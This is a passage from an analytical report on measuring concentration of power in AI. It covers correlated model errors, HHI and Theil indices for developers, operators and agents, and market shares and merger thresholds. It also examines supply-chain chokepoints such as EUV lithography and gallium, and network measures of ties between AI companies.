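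Some measures exaggerate how similar models are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, so a surprising outcome pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. For example, two people who independently answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

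Models may also fail on the same questions because those questions are hard. When Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) accounted for difficulty in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, most of the correlations from earlier studies shrank, and some turned negative. But they inferred difficulty from the models' answers, so a blind spot shared by all the models would look like a hard question. They found that OpenAI's models seemed uncorrelated when analysed alone but correlated when other companies' models were included.

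Kohli avoided this problem by measuring difficulty by how much 100 people disagreed. Difficulty explained 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy on the main dataset, and up to about a third on others with a finer grading. This favours shared flaws as the explanation, at least for those models. The cause matters less to someone who needs a second opinion, because asking another model won't help if every available one approves the same bad contract.

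Correlation between models matters for selecting people as well as for getting answers right. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If each employer ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of them may have been unsuitable for the job, so the gap may not all be unfair exclusion.

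In *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari had 50 AI agents choose among 20 simulated freight carriers. On the first day, up to 76% of requests went to one carrier, which was the most common first choice of GPT, Claude and Gemini agents. Mixing the three models had no clear effect on concentration, but showing each carrier's remaining capacity reduced it by a third. A fixed scoring rule also sent most requests to a few carriers, so the agents may simply have drawn the same sensible conclusion from the same data. By contrast, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that different models produced very different market shares for the same products in an online shop.

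Open-ended writing is harder to assess. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that 25 models' metaphors about time formed two clusters, one around a river and one around a weaver. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models and found a river in 80.5% of the answers and many rarer images in the rest. Time was one of the least varied of their 12 topics. Without human answers for comparison, nobody knows how much of the sameness is specific to AI.

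### Developer, operator and agent

Different people control different things about the same agent. The developer trains the model and, if it hosts the model, can change it or cut off access. An operator gives its copies their instructions and tools. The agent has some latitude in how it carries out a task. For the thousand copies, each decision has its own HHI:

| Decision | Who decides | HHI |
|---|---|---|
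| Whether the model stays available | The developer | 10,000 |
| Which tasks and tools the copies get | Four operators | 3,000 |
| How to do a task, if copies are independent | 1,000 agents | 10 |
| How to do a task, if ρ = 0.5 | In effect, two agents | About 5,000 |

Calculating a single figure requires weighting each party's control. If the developer has 50% of the control over each copy, its operator 40% and the agent 10%, the HHI is 2,980. If the weights are 10%, 20% and 70%, the HHI falls to 225. But if training determines how the agents use their latitude, their 70% arguably belongs to the developer, which raises the developer's share to 80% and the HHI to 6,520.

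Percentages also don't show who can overrule whom. A developer that can shut down every copy has power over all four operators, even if a measurer gives that ability a weight of 1%.

These shares depend on how the developer releases its model. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agentic Inequality* that hosted access spares users the cost of running a model but can leave them dependent on the provider's updates and terms. With open weights, operators hold the model themselves and need their own computing power and engineers. If all four operators ran their copies on their own machines, the HHI for keeping the model available would fall from 10,000 to 3,000. If they all rented machines from one cloud company, it would return to 10,000, because they would all depend on that company instead of the developer.

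### Unequal access to agents

Operators' shares leave out everyone who has no agents. Sharp and colleagues divide unequal access into availability, quality and quantity. An agent is available to a user if it is on offer and legal to use, and the user can afford it and knows how to use it. The Gini coefficient for the number of copies each of the four operators has is 0.25. Including six more organisations that want agents but can't get any raises it to 0.70.

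An agent's quality includes its reasoning, speed, reliability, access to tools and disposition. An aggressive agent may do well in a negotiation and badly in customer service, so one quality score can't fit every use. According to *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026), early evidence suggests that weaker agents predictably lose when they negotiate with stronger ones. In such cases, the user with the stronger agent has power over the other user.

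How much extra copies help depends on the task. An operator with 400 copies can answer four times as many letters as one with 100. But if both ask all their copies the same question and ρ is 0.5, each operator gets the equivalent of about two independent opinions. Sharp and colleagues likewise expect steeply diminishing returns from near-identical agents, and say that several weaker but varied agents may outperform a single better one.

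### Ownership links

Companies with separate names may have owners in common, or one may own part of another. Competition economists adjust for this with the modified HHI, or MHHI. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2020), in *Theory and Measurement of Common Ownership*, start from the weight κ (kappa) that one company's managers give to another's profits, relative to their own company's. Then:

MHHI = HHI + 10,000 × sum of κ(f, g) × s(f) × s(g), over all ordered pairs of different companies f and g

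Suppose companies A and B each have half the market, so the HHI is 5,000. A buys 20% of B but gets no say in B's decisions. A's managers now value a dollar of B's profit at 20 cents, while B's managers still ignore A's profit. With market shares written as fractions, the link adds 10,000 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 500 points, for an MHHI of 5,500.

If the same stake gave A full control of B, A would run B as if a dollar of A's profit were worth five dollars of B's, because A keeps only a fifth of B's profit. This would add another 12,500 points and bring the MHHI to 18,000, well above the figure for a monopoly.

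With common ownership, the same investor has shares in both companies. Researchers usually assume that investors influence managers in proportion to their stakes, which gives:

κ(A, B) = (sum over investors of stake in A × stake in B) / (sum over investors of stake in A squared)

Suppose a fund owns 20% of A and 20% of B. If one other investor owns the remaining 80% of A and another owns the remaining 80% of B, κ is 0.04/0.68, or 0.06, and the MHHI is 5,294. If thousands of tiny shareholders hold the remaining 80% of each company instead, the fund is the only investor with significant weight, so κ is almost 1 and the MHHI is almost 10,000, as if the companies had merged. Backus and colleagues say research on corporate governance offers little guidance on how much influence investors really have.

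Such links exist in AI. Google, which sells its own models, has invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. The effect on the MHHI would depend mostly on how much control the investor has. If two developers each have 20% of the market, a 10% stake by one in the other adds 40 points without control and 4,040 with full control. If a chip company has no share of the model market, its stake in one developer adds nothing, but stakes in two rivals would link them as the fund links A and B.

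AI companies can also depend on other firms through contracts, not just ownership. Hindustan Times' *The small club of AI giants* (2026), which summarises a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, describes OpenAI and Anthropic as relying on long-term computing partnerships. The MHHI doesn't measure a supplier's leverage under such a contract.

Backus and colleagues add that the MHHI need not be related to prices unless companies sell interchangeable products and compete by choosing how much to produce. AI developers sell different models at prices they set, so the weights κ are more informative than the MHHI.

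### Companies and countries

The choice of unit matters even more when choosing between companies and countries. Akimitsu counts the organisations that release frontier models and finds that the HHI stays near 500, equivalent to about 20 equal developers. When the same models are grouped by country, the HHI rises from about 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in the first seven months of 2026, equivalent to a fall from 3.4 equal countries to 1.8.

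A higher index for countries was inevitable, because grouping companies by country raises the HHI just as merging them would. The trend is more informative, but the 2026 figure of 5,539 rests on only 23 models. A split of 16, 6 and 1 models among three countries would give that figure. If one of the 16 had come from the country with 6, the index would have been 5,198. In 2025, a complete year, China released 79 of the 164 models and the United States 68, which puts the index at just over 4,000. The rise since 2023 is therefore real by this count, but the 2026 figure is probably weak evidence of how fast it is continuing.

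The right index depends on the decision. American developers set their prices separately, so a customer looking for a better deal faces many actors. But if the US government can bar all of them from serving a foreign country, they are a single actor to customers there.

### Reporting several levels at once

Splitting the Theil index into inequality between and within groups avoids having to choose one level. The formula is:

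T = sum over groups of S × ln(S/P) + sum over groups of S × T(group)

S is a group's share of the total, P is its share of the actors, and T(group) is the Theil index among its own members. Groups can contain smaller groups, so T(group) can be split in the same way.

In the earlier example, two Chinese companies had 75,000 and 125,000 chips and two American ones had 200,000 and 600,000. Suppose each company has two research teams. The largest company gives one team 500,000 chips and the other 100,000, while each of the other companies splits its chips equally between its teams.

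| Level | Theil index | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Between countries | 0.19 | 43% |
| Between companies in the same country | 0.11 | 25% |
| Between teams in the same company | 0.15 | 32% |
| All teams | 0.45 | 100% |

A table like this would show whether a fall in inequality between countries came with a rise within them. But the between-group part of the index compares averages per member, so it misses the advantage of having more members. If all thousand copies of the model had the same computing power, the Theil index would be zero at every level, even though one operator runs four times as many copies as another.

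The effective number with q = 1 can be split into factors that multiply to give the total. The thousand equal copies have one developer, an effective 3.6 operators and an effective 278 copies per operator, and 1 × 3.6 × 278 is about 1,000.

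## Market shares of AI models

Competition authorities screen mergers with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) by defining a market, calculating each company's share of it and comparing the index with fixed thresholds. These steps are hard to apply to AI models because the result depends on which models compete with one another and on what counts as use.

### Thresholds and the choice of market

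Under the 2023 US Merger Guidelines, the agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged company over 30% of the market. The companies can try to rebut the presumption. These thresholds are conventions, and the 2010 guidelines set the HHI thresholds at an increase of 200 points and a level of 2,500. The thresholds didn't change in 2026, and Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a review of the third quarter, still treats the 2023 guidelines as current.

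The EU is about to change its own. The European Commission published draft guidelines in April 2026 to replace those of 2004 and 2008, and The Business Times' *Europe rewrites merger playbook in bid to rival US, China* reported in early December that it would adopt the new version within days. According to Mondaq, a merger would normally raise no concern under the draft if it met any of these conditions:

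- The companies' combined share is below 25%.
- Their combined share is below 50% and the HHI rises by less than 150.
- The HHI ends below 1,000.
- The HHI ends between 1,000 and 2,000 and rises by less than 250.

The draft drops an earlier category for mergers that add less than 150 points in a market above 2,000. The law firm Reed Smith points out that the same tests would also cover mergers between companies that don't compete, which currently have a limit of a 30% share.

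Competition authorities often define a market by asking whether a single seller of all the products in it could profitably raise prices by about 5%. Suppose the only seller of closed models, which customers can use but not download, keeps 45 cents of each dollar after running costs. A 5% price rise is profitable only if the seller loses less than 5/(5 + 45), or 10%, of its sales. If more than 10% of sales would move to open-weight models, the market has to include those models too.

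Whether open-weight models count as part of the market can decide a merger case. Suppose three companies have 44%, 36% and 20% of the market for closed models, and the two smaller ones want to merge. The HHI would rise from 3,632 to 5,072, far above the US threshold. If the market also included open-weight models with the same total sales, split evenly among five developers, each closed-model company's share would halve and the merger would raise the HHI from 1,408 to 1,768. The US agencies would no longer presume harm, although the merger would still fail all four EU tests.

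Regulators can also reach different conclusions about the same merger. In February 2026 the US Department of Justice cleared the merger of the image libraries Getty Images and Shutterstock without conditions, partly because AI image generators now compete with them. But Britain's competition authority required the companies to sell Shutterstock's editorial business before merging, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026).

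### Four ways to measure a share

Thomas (2026), in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, examines four yardsticks: turnover, token volume, downloads and web traffic.

Market shares based on revenue leave out free users and any open-weight model that a company downloads and runs on its own machines. Many sellers also bundle a model with a search engine or office software, so anyone calculating these shares has to decide how much of the price to assign to the model.

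Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write, and developers usually charge by the token. Token volume includes cheap and free use that revenue understates, but it overstates the share of models that use more tokens for the same task. In a study of demand for language models, Demirer finds that open-source models cost 90% less than closed models of the same intelligence. If open-weight models supplied 62% of tokens at a tenth of the price, they would earn 14% of the revenue. MindStudio's *Open Weights vs Closed Weights* reports that developers of closed models still earn most of the revenue, despite supplying fewer tokens.

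Most public token counts come from routing platforms, which send customers' requests to many companies' models. Each platform covers only part of total use. According to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*, open-weight models' share of tokens on one such platform, Vercel's AI Gateway, rose from about 11% in April 2026 to 62% on August 22. The investor Tunguz (2025) reported that their share on another platform, OpenRouter, was stable at 22–25% during 2025, apart from a brief spike. Tunguz later reported that it had reached 69.1% by June 2026, when the share on Vercel was about 29%.

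A gap of 40 points between two platforms shows how much market share figures depend on each platform's customers. AIMultiple explains that OpenRouter's statistics omit developers who use their own accounts with a model's provider, including many large companies. More than half of OpenRouter's use comes from outside the United States, and Chinese developers use it heavily. Customers of a routing platform can also change models easily, so these figures probably overstate how often customers switch models in the market as a whole.

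Download counts indicate interest in open-weight models but exclude closed ones. They also do not measure how many people use a model, because one download may serve a million users or none. Automated systems can inflate the counts by downloading the same file repeatedly. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses unique downloads instead of the raw count from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models.

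Web traffic measures the audience for chatbots, but it misses phone apps, models inside other companies' products and models that run on private machines. It also counts a single question the same as an hour's work. Kantrowitz (2026), in *New Data*, reports that Claude has far fewer users than ChatGPT or Gemini, but that time spent with it rose from about ten minutes a day in June 2025 to more than thirty by early 2026.

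### The latest shares

The next table includes phone-app users, a measure similar to web traffic, because their shares are more complete. The first row comes from MindStudio, the second from *The Open-Weight AI War* (2026), which cites Hugging Face's figures for models with more than a billion parameters, and the third from Kantrowitz. Most of the HHI figures are minimums, since any company missing from the list would add to the sum of squares.

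| Yardstick | Shares | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens on Vercel, summer 2026 | DeepSeek 25.2%, Anthropic 24.5% | At least 1,235 |
| Downloads from Hugging Face, late 2025 | Meta 23.2%, Alibaba 20%, Mistral 6.8%, DeepSeek 3.8% | At least 999 |
| Daily US app users, January 2026 | ChatGPT 45.3%, Gemini 25.1%, Grok 15.2% | 2,913 to 3,121 |

The rankings have little in common. DeepSeek narrowly leads Anthropic in tokens on Vercel but is well behind Meta and Alibaba in downloads, and neither DeepSeek nor Anthropic is among the three leading apps. The rankings also come from different dates, which matters because the market changes quickly. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that, by downloads and several other measures, Chinese open models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then widened their lead.

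Only the app market has a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) clearly above 1,800, the US threshold for a highly concentrated market. Vercel's HHI could be anywhere from just over 1,235 to 3,765, depending on how many companies share the remaining half of its tokens. Akimitsu's estimate for model usage, about 1,150, is slightly below that range.

The download figure depends on who counts as the supplier. Another 15.6% of downloads were compressed versions that individuals had made from the developers' models. If all of these were versions of Meta's models and were attributed to Meta, its share would rise to 38.8% and the minimum HHI to 1,966.

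Thomas concludes that when nobody can measure shares across a whole market, the usual steps of defining the market, calculating shares and assessing power merge into a single analysis of competition. An authority then looks at effects instead of checking a share against a threshold. For instance, it could ask a company's customers what they would do if its prices rose or its model got worse. Thomas calls for more research of this kind, especially surveys. However, customers may not later do what they said they would.

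### Why concentration and market power come apart

A large share may only reflect efficiency, and how much power it gives a company depends on what happens when the company raises prices. In 1981 William Landes and Richard Posner gave a formula for a large company that faces many small rivals:

profit margin = S/(e + r × (1 − S))

The margin is the part of the price above the cost of one more unit. S is the company's share. When the price rises by 1%, total demand falls by e% and rivals expand by r%. Demirer's preliminary estimate of the response of demand is just above 1, so we use e = 1.

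| Share | Rivals' response (r) | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 43% |
| 60% | 10 | 12% |
| 20% | 0 | 20% |

A company with 60% of the market has little power if its rivals can expand quickly. It has less than a company with 20% whose rivals can't expand, perhaps because they can't get chips.

Hovenkamp (2026) argues in *Assessing Antitrust Market Power for Digital Products* that market shares are weaker evidence of market power in digital markets because customers and rivals respond more strongly. Many products are free, switching is easy and people use several services at once, so shares can shift abruptly. Hovenkamp's examples of successful entry include DeepSeek and Grok, but both had wealthy backers, so they are better evidence that rich newcomers can enter than that small ones can.

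Measuring margins directly is also difficult. Hovenkamp notes that serving one more customer can cost almost nothing, and that there is no workable way to include the cost of developing a product that keeps changing. An AI developer could therefore have a high margin on each answer and still lose money after paying to train its models. Some researchers look for falls in quality instead of price rises.

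A low HHI can be just as misleading. If ten suppliers each have 10% of a market, the HHI is only 1,000, but customers who have built their software around one model may have to accept a price rise. Demirer finds that more firms now use several models, but most still concentrate their use on one. This could be because switching costs are high or because one model is best for the firm's work.

Under guidelines the European Commission adopted in September 2026, a market share below 40% is only a soft indication that a company isn't dominant. Mondaq's *EU Article 102 Guidelines* explains that switching costs, network effects, data and customers' dependence can still make it dominant. In the same month, an EU court upheld a ban on a hotel-booking platform's purchase of a flight-booking agency. The deal would have added less than one percentage point to the platform's share, but it would have entrenched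 an already dominant position, according to National Law Review's *Brussels Regulatory Brief* (2026). A deal this small barely changes the HHI, which rises by only 60 points if a company with 60% of a market buys one with 0.5%.

Some deals avoid the calculation. Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion to license technology from the chip start-up Groq and hire its leaders. According to Mondaq's review of early 2026, companies often don't have to report such deals to the US agencies, because a non-exclusive licence and job offers don't count as an acquisition. Sharma (2026) writes in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* that cloud companies' investments in AI developers can bind the developers to firms they might otherwise displace.

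Even so, there is a good case for keeping the HHI as a first screen, because companies can calculate it before they agree to merge and authorities can't investigate every deal in depth. The International Competition Network's *Topics on Assessment of Dominance in Digital Markets* (2024) treats shares as indirect evidence, to be read together with barriers to entry and expansion. A screen works badly only if authorities treat a pass as proof that a deal is harmless. The EU's more flexible approach also has a drawback, according to Tommaso Valletti, a former chief competition economist at the Commission, who told Bloomberg that consultancies would overwhelm regulators with arguments for the benefits of mergers.

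### Tracking entry and movement

Schrepel and Auer (2026), in *Special Issue*, observe that digital products change every few months, so a company's market share today may be a poor guide to its share next year. For this reason, Aoki (2026), in *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets*, proposes a dashboard with separate indices for market power, entry and scaling, innovation, mobility, switching, and access to strategic inputs. The weight on each index would vary between technologies and over time.

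According to Kantrowitz's figures, ChatGPT's share of daily US chatbot app users fell from 69.1% to 45.3% between January 2025 and January 2026, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.1% and Grok's from 1.6% to 15.2%. The minimum HHI, calculated from these three shares alone, fell from 4,993 to 2,913. A simple measure of mobility, half the sum of the absolute changes in share, shows that at least 24% of the market shifted between companies that year. The share of chatbot users with at least two apps rose from 5% at the end of 2023 to 20% at the end of 2025.

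Market shares can shift without users switching, though. The market grew by 152% over that year. If the number of daily users grew at that rate, ChatGPT's users increased by about 65% even as its share fell. Its rivals may have mostly attracted new users, in which case the shift is weak evidence that ChatGPT's existing users would leave if the service got worse. This is a good reason to track mobility and switching separately, as Aoki suggests.

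### Whether scale leads to a few firms

The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argue that the market for the most advanced models may become extremely concentrated. Training such a model is expensive, and a company with more customers can spread the cost over more sales. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of their study, cites estimates that Google's Gemini cost $650 million to train and that the cost of training frontier models was doubling every six months. Latecomers also struggle to get data, since 79% of major US news sites had blocked OpenAI's web crawlers. Korinek and Vipra expect developers to merge with suppliers of chips and data and with sellers of consumer products, and fear that one or two providers could eventually control much of the economy.

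If training costs grow faster than earnings, the market could support fewer developers. Suppose developers together earn $40 billion a year after running costs, and a competitive model costs $5 billion to train. The market can then support at most eight developers. If training costs double every six months and earnings double every year, it can support at most four developers after one year and two after two years. If earnings also double every six months, the limit stays at eight.

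*Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, a paper by Küsters and Kullas from the German think tank cep, finds that competition between models has intensified since 2024 and that no winner-takes-most market has so far emerged. Demirer reports frequent turnover among the leading models and their creators, as well as falling prices. In March 2024, cep had warned that high fixed costs, switching costs and vertical integration threatened competition, according to its earlier paper *Competition in Generative AI*.

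Open-weight models are part of the reason, because they let companies build specialised services without paying to train a large model, as CERRE's *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (2025) notes. However, this can make those companies dependent on the few developers that do pay. Korinek and Vipra's argument is also about the most advanced models, so growth in cheaper ones only partly tests it. If open-weight developers stopped releasing models close to the frontier, the cost of training could again determine how many companies compete.

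In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) considers the market's structure unsettled and describes four scenarios that differ in how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build them. Korinek and Vipra's prediction matches the scenario in which models stay distinct and expensive to build. If models become interchangeable but remain expensive to build, a few large companies still produce them, but profits move to infrastructure. Suppliers of chips and computing power do well in all four scenarios, so they could hold much of the power even in a market with many competing models.

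## Concentration and dependence in the AI supply chain

AI models run in data centres, which need chips and electricity, and making chips takes specialised machines and refined minerals. Many competing models can therefore depend on the same few suppliers. Akimitsu tested this by calculating an HHI for most layers of the supply chain, as of July 2026.

### Concentration by layer

High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, and advanced packaging joins the two into a working unit. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines print the finest circuits on chips. The table's figures by firm and for minerals are Akimitsu's. The other figures by country come from regrouping the same firms by headquarters location.

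| Layer | Largest share | HHI by firm | HHI by country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model usage | 19% (one provider) | 1,149 | About 5,450 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | At least 3,969 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | About 6,600 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | At least 8,100 |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Copper refining | 48% (China) | No figure | 2,584 |
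| Cobalt refining | 79% (China) | No figure | 6,241 |
| Rare-earth processing | 90% (China) | No figure | 8,100 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | No figure | 9,804 |

Akimitsu concludes that concentration is lowest where regulators look hardest, among models and cloud companies, and rises steeply towards the physical inputs.

Each index is a minimum because Akimitsu omits suppliers that a source groups as "other". This makes little difference when one supplier dominates. TSMC, a Taiwanese chip manufacturer, has 90% of advanced packaging, which adds 90², or 8,100, to the index. If a single rival had the remaining 10%, the index would rise only to 8,200.

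In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon had 28% of the cloud computing market, Microsoft 20% and Google 15%, according to ServerNews' *Рынок облачных услуг во II квартале показал самый высокий темп роста*, a Russian trade report. These shares put the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares, at 1,409 or more, and that minimum is almost exactly Akimitsu's figure. If the other 37% belonged to companies about as large as Google, the index could reach 1,908, above the US threshold for a highly concentrated market. That is unlikely, since many smaller providers share the rest.

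Akimitsu also labels the figures by data quality. "Measured" figures come from official counts, such as national gallium output, and "derived" figures are calculated from measured components. "Modeled" figures are documented estimates, such as those an industry body gives for shares of cobalt refining. "Proxy" figures stand in for something harder to observe, as cloud revenue does for installed computing capacity.

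The chip figures broadly agree with those of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* puts SK Hynix's share of high-bandwidth memory at over 50% and TSMC's share of manufacturing for the most advanced chips at 90%. It also confirms that ASML, a Dutch company, is the only seller of EUV machines. It has no comparable figure for packaging and notes that Samsung and Intel also have in-house capacity, so the packaging figure of 8,100 is less certain than the 10,000 for lithography.

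### How far the gradient holds

The figure for models is the least reliable because it comes from one routing platform, OpenRouter. Among US users of chatbot apps, the HHI was at least 2,913 in January 2026, about twice the figure for cloud computing. By that measure, concentration falls from models to cloud computing, then rises again. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* partly supports Akimitsu's view that the model market is competitive. The number of developers with a model that offered the best quality for its price rose from two to eight in three years, and models usually kept that position for only a few months. However, a market can have this kind of turnover and still be dominated by a few sellers.

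The other problem is that Akimitsu compares firms in some layers with countries in others, which distorts the comparison because grouping firms by country raises the HHI. Model usage has an HHI of 1,149 by firm, while gallium production has one of 9,804 by country. But Chinese developers had about 66% of usage on OpenRouter and American ones 33%, so the HHI for model usage by country is about 5,450. That is more than twice the figure for copper refining and not far below the one for cobalt. Gallium's HHI is 1.8 times this figure, compared with 8.5 times the figure by firm.

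Treating a country as one actor is reasonable if its government can control the sales of all its producers. China, for example, required export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024, after which the price outside China rose sharply.

Within each mineral, concentration falls towards the raw material, so even on a single scale the figures don't rise steadily up the supply chain. Graphite has a concentration index of 1,833 for reserves in the ground, 6,114 for mining and 8,649 for processing. China has only 1.3% of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79% of the metal. Akimitsu infers that investment in refineries created most of this concentration, so investment elsewhere could reduce it.

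The study reports no HHI for electricity. A typical new power plant in the United States waits about five years to connect to the grid, so slow approvals can limit a data centre no matter how many companies sell electricity.

### Leverage through price and through refusal

Many of the scarce minerals make up a tiny part of a chip's cost. If an input's share of a product's cost is θ (theta), Akimitsu shows that a small price rise increases the cost of the product by:

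% rise in product's cost = θ × % rise in input's price

Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make and contains $1 worth of a rare metal, so θ is 0.01%. If the metal's price rises tenfold, the chip costs $9 more to make, an increase of less than 0.1%. But if the only supplier refuses to sell the metal and nothing can replace it, the manufacturer can't make the chip at all. Akimitsu therefore sees the danger as losing the input, not paying more for it. El Español's *La carrera por la IA está en manos de muy pocos* reports a similar OECD warning that a company controlling critical infrastructure can refuse to supply others without explicitly abusing prices.

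The formula describes ordinary price rises, but a sole supplier might demand much more. If the metal in the chip cost $1,001, the chip would cost 10% more, and a manufacturer with healthy profits would probably pay. A small cost share reflects what customers pay today, so it doesn't limit the money or political concessions a supplier could get by threatening not to sell.

How long such leverage lasts depends on how quickly others can build an alternative. Gallium and EUV lithography both have an index near 10,000, but aluminium refineries already process ore that contains traces of gallium. Western countries refine about a third of the world's alumina and recover almost none of its gallium. Akimitsu cites an estimate that the ore already being processed could yield five times current gallium production if refineries installed the equipment to recover it. The OECD notes that ASML's two main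 rivals, Nikon and Canon, haven't managed to produce a working EUV machine. A customer cut off from gallium would probably have alternatives sooner than one cut off from ASML, although refineries take years to build and Chinese producers could undercut newcomers.

### A network of reported ties

An HHI for each layer doesn't show which companies depend on which. To map those ties, Cen and colleagues searched the web for deals and partnerships involving 36 model providers, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract ties between organisations from more than 13,000 documents. They checked 50 of these by hand and fully confirmed 45. One had the wrong status, and the sources for the other four were unavailable.

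The next table covers established ties between companies. A tie counts once for each month in which documents report it, and a company's share is its share of these monthly ties.

| Part of the network | Companies | Gini | Share of top 10% | HHI (0 to 1) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ties | 3,677 | 0.835 | 80% | 0.020 | 51.0 |
| Investment | 2,020 | 0.780 | 73% | 0.012 | 83.1 |
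| Supply of goods and services | 1,705 | 0.831 | 79% | 0.025 | 39.7 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 86% | 0.054 | 18.4 |
| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 71% | 0.026 | 38.2 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 85% | 0.036 | 27.6 |

A Gini coefficient of 0.835 suggests extreme concentration, but an HHI of 0.020 (about 200 on the usual scale) suggests hardly any. The two results are compatible because the HHI also depends on the number of companies. If all 3,677 companies had equal shares, the HHI would be 0.00027. The actual HHI is about 72 times as high because the shares are very uneven, but it is still only as high as it would be for 51 companies with equal shares.

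These figures are not comparable with Akimitsu's, because Cen and colleagues count reported ties across hardware as a whole, while Akimitsu measures shares of narrow markets. Computing and hardware have an HHI of about 540 by Cen and colleagues' count, while single steps in making chips score up to 10,000 in Akimitsu's study. ASML can be the only seller of an essential machine and still have few ties, because few companies buy it.

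Cen and colleagues also tracked the network in three-month periods up to June 2026. They write that the Gini coefficient, the share of the top 10% and 1/HHI all trended roughly upward, and conclude that concentration is rising. But 1/HHI is the effective number of companies, so if it rose, the HHI fell and ties became less concentrated by that measure.

The growing share of the top 10% doesn't support the conclusion either, because it is another measure of inequality. The size of that group depends on the size of the network, so if the network grows from 1,000 companies to 2,000, the top 10% grows from 100 companies to 200. Together, the three trends are consistent with many small companies joining the network while most of the ties spread across more large companies. They don't support the researchers' suggestion that activity among the largest companies is outpacing the growth of the fringe.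 Evidence for that would have to include a rise in the HHI or in the share of a fixed number of companies, such as the top five.

### Which company comes first

Which company is the most powerful in this network depends on how one measures power. The first four rows of the next table cover several kinds of ties, including investment and partnership, while the last row covers only the supply of goods and services.

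| Measure | What it measures | First | Second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of links | Direct ties to other actors | Google (1,345) | Nvidia (1,163) |
| PageRank | Links from well-linked actors, which count for more | OpenAI (0.051) | Nvidia (0.044) |
| Betweenness | Share of the shortest routes between other actors that pass through the company | Google (0.163) | Nvidia (0.120) |
| Two-step reach | Actors downstream of the company within two links | Nvidia (1,817) | Google (1,773) |
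| SpringRank | Position in a hierarchy that places suppliers above their customers | TSMC (1.60) | Groq (1.41) |

OpenAI's lead in PageRank may reflect dependence as much as power. Standard PageRank passes importance along each link, and these links run from supplier to customer and from investor to recipient, so a company can score well by receiving chips and money from important companies. When Cen and colleagues include only supply ties, Nvidia drops to eighth in PageRank, although it reaches at most two fewer actors within two steps than the highest-scoring company on that measure.

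None of these measures shows what would happen if a company stopped supplying its customers. Suppose one manufacturer makes chips for one designer, the designer sells them to three cloud companies, each cloud company serves ten developers, and none of these customers has another supplier.

| Company | Links | Two-step reach | Companies that lose supply if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 1 | 4 | 34 |
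| Designer | 4 | 33 | 33 |
| Each cloud company | 11 | 10 | 10 |

The manufacturer has the fewest links and the most dependants. SpringRank would rank it first even if a second manufacturer could take over at once, so that nobody lost supply. Finding chokepoints requires knowing how easily customers could replace each supplier, which the links don't show. Cen and colleagues infer that the network is sensitive to the failure of companies that connect its clusters. That is plausible for Nvidia, but the same method ranks TSMC only eighth in computing and hardware, even though TSMC says its technology goes into 99% of AI accelerators.

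Position in the supply hierarchy misses other kinds of power too. The United States has the lowest SpringRank because it appears in the hierarchy as a buyer. The ranking leaves out regulation, so it doesn't count the country's ability to block chip exports.

The choice of where to search also shapes the results. The 15 most connected companies are all among the 36 the researchers searched for by name. Snowflake, a data-storage company on that list, has 481 links, while TSMC, which isn't on it, has at most 206. The effective number for models is 27.6, below 36, which Cen and colleagues take as a sign of good coverage. But searching for 36 companies by name would tend to give them most of the links even if the search missed many others.

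Public documents leave out confidential contracts and seldom reveal how much one company buys from another. The search was in English and couldn't get past paywalls. The size of even a well-publicised deal can be unclear. Some documents from February 2026 reported Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI as up to $100 billion and others as about $20 billion, but the network records one investment tie either way. Repeated coverage can also inflate a relationship's weight. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI counts 48 times because it appears in all 48 months, while a larger deal that made the news once would count once.

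Some companies in the supply chain depend on each other. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI has committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI needs the computing capacity, and Microsoft would lose a huge customer if OpenAI failed. Recording these ties as separate links does not show which company could more easily end the relationship.

### Who owns computing capacity and who uses it

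Computing capacity is easier to measure than dependence, and estimates exist for individual companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, counting each chip as the number of Nvidia H100s that would match its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic.

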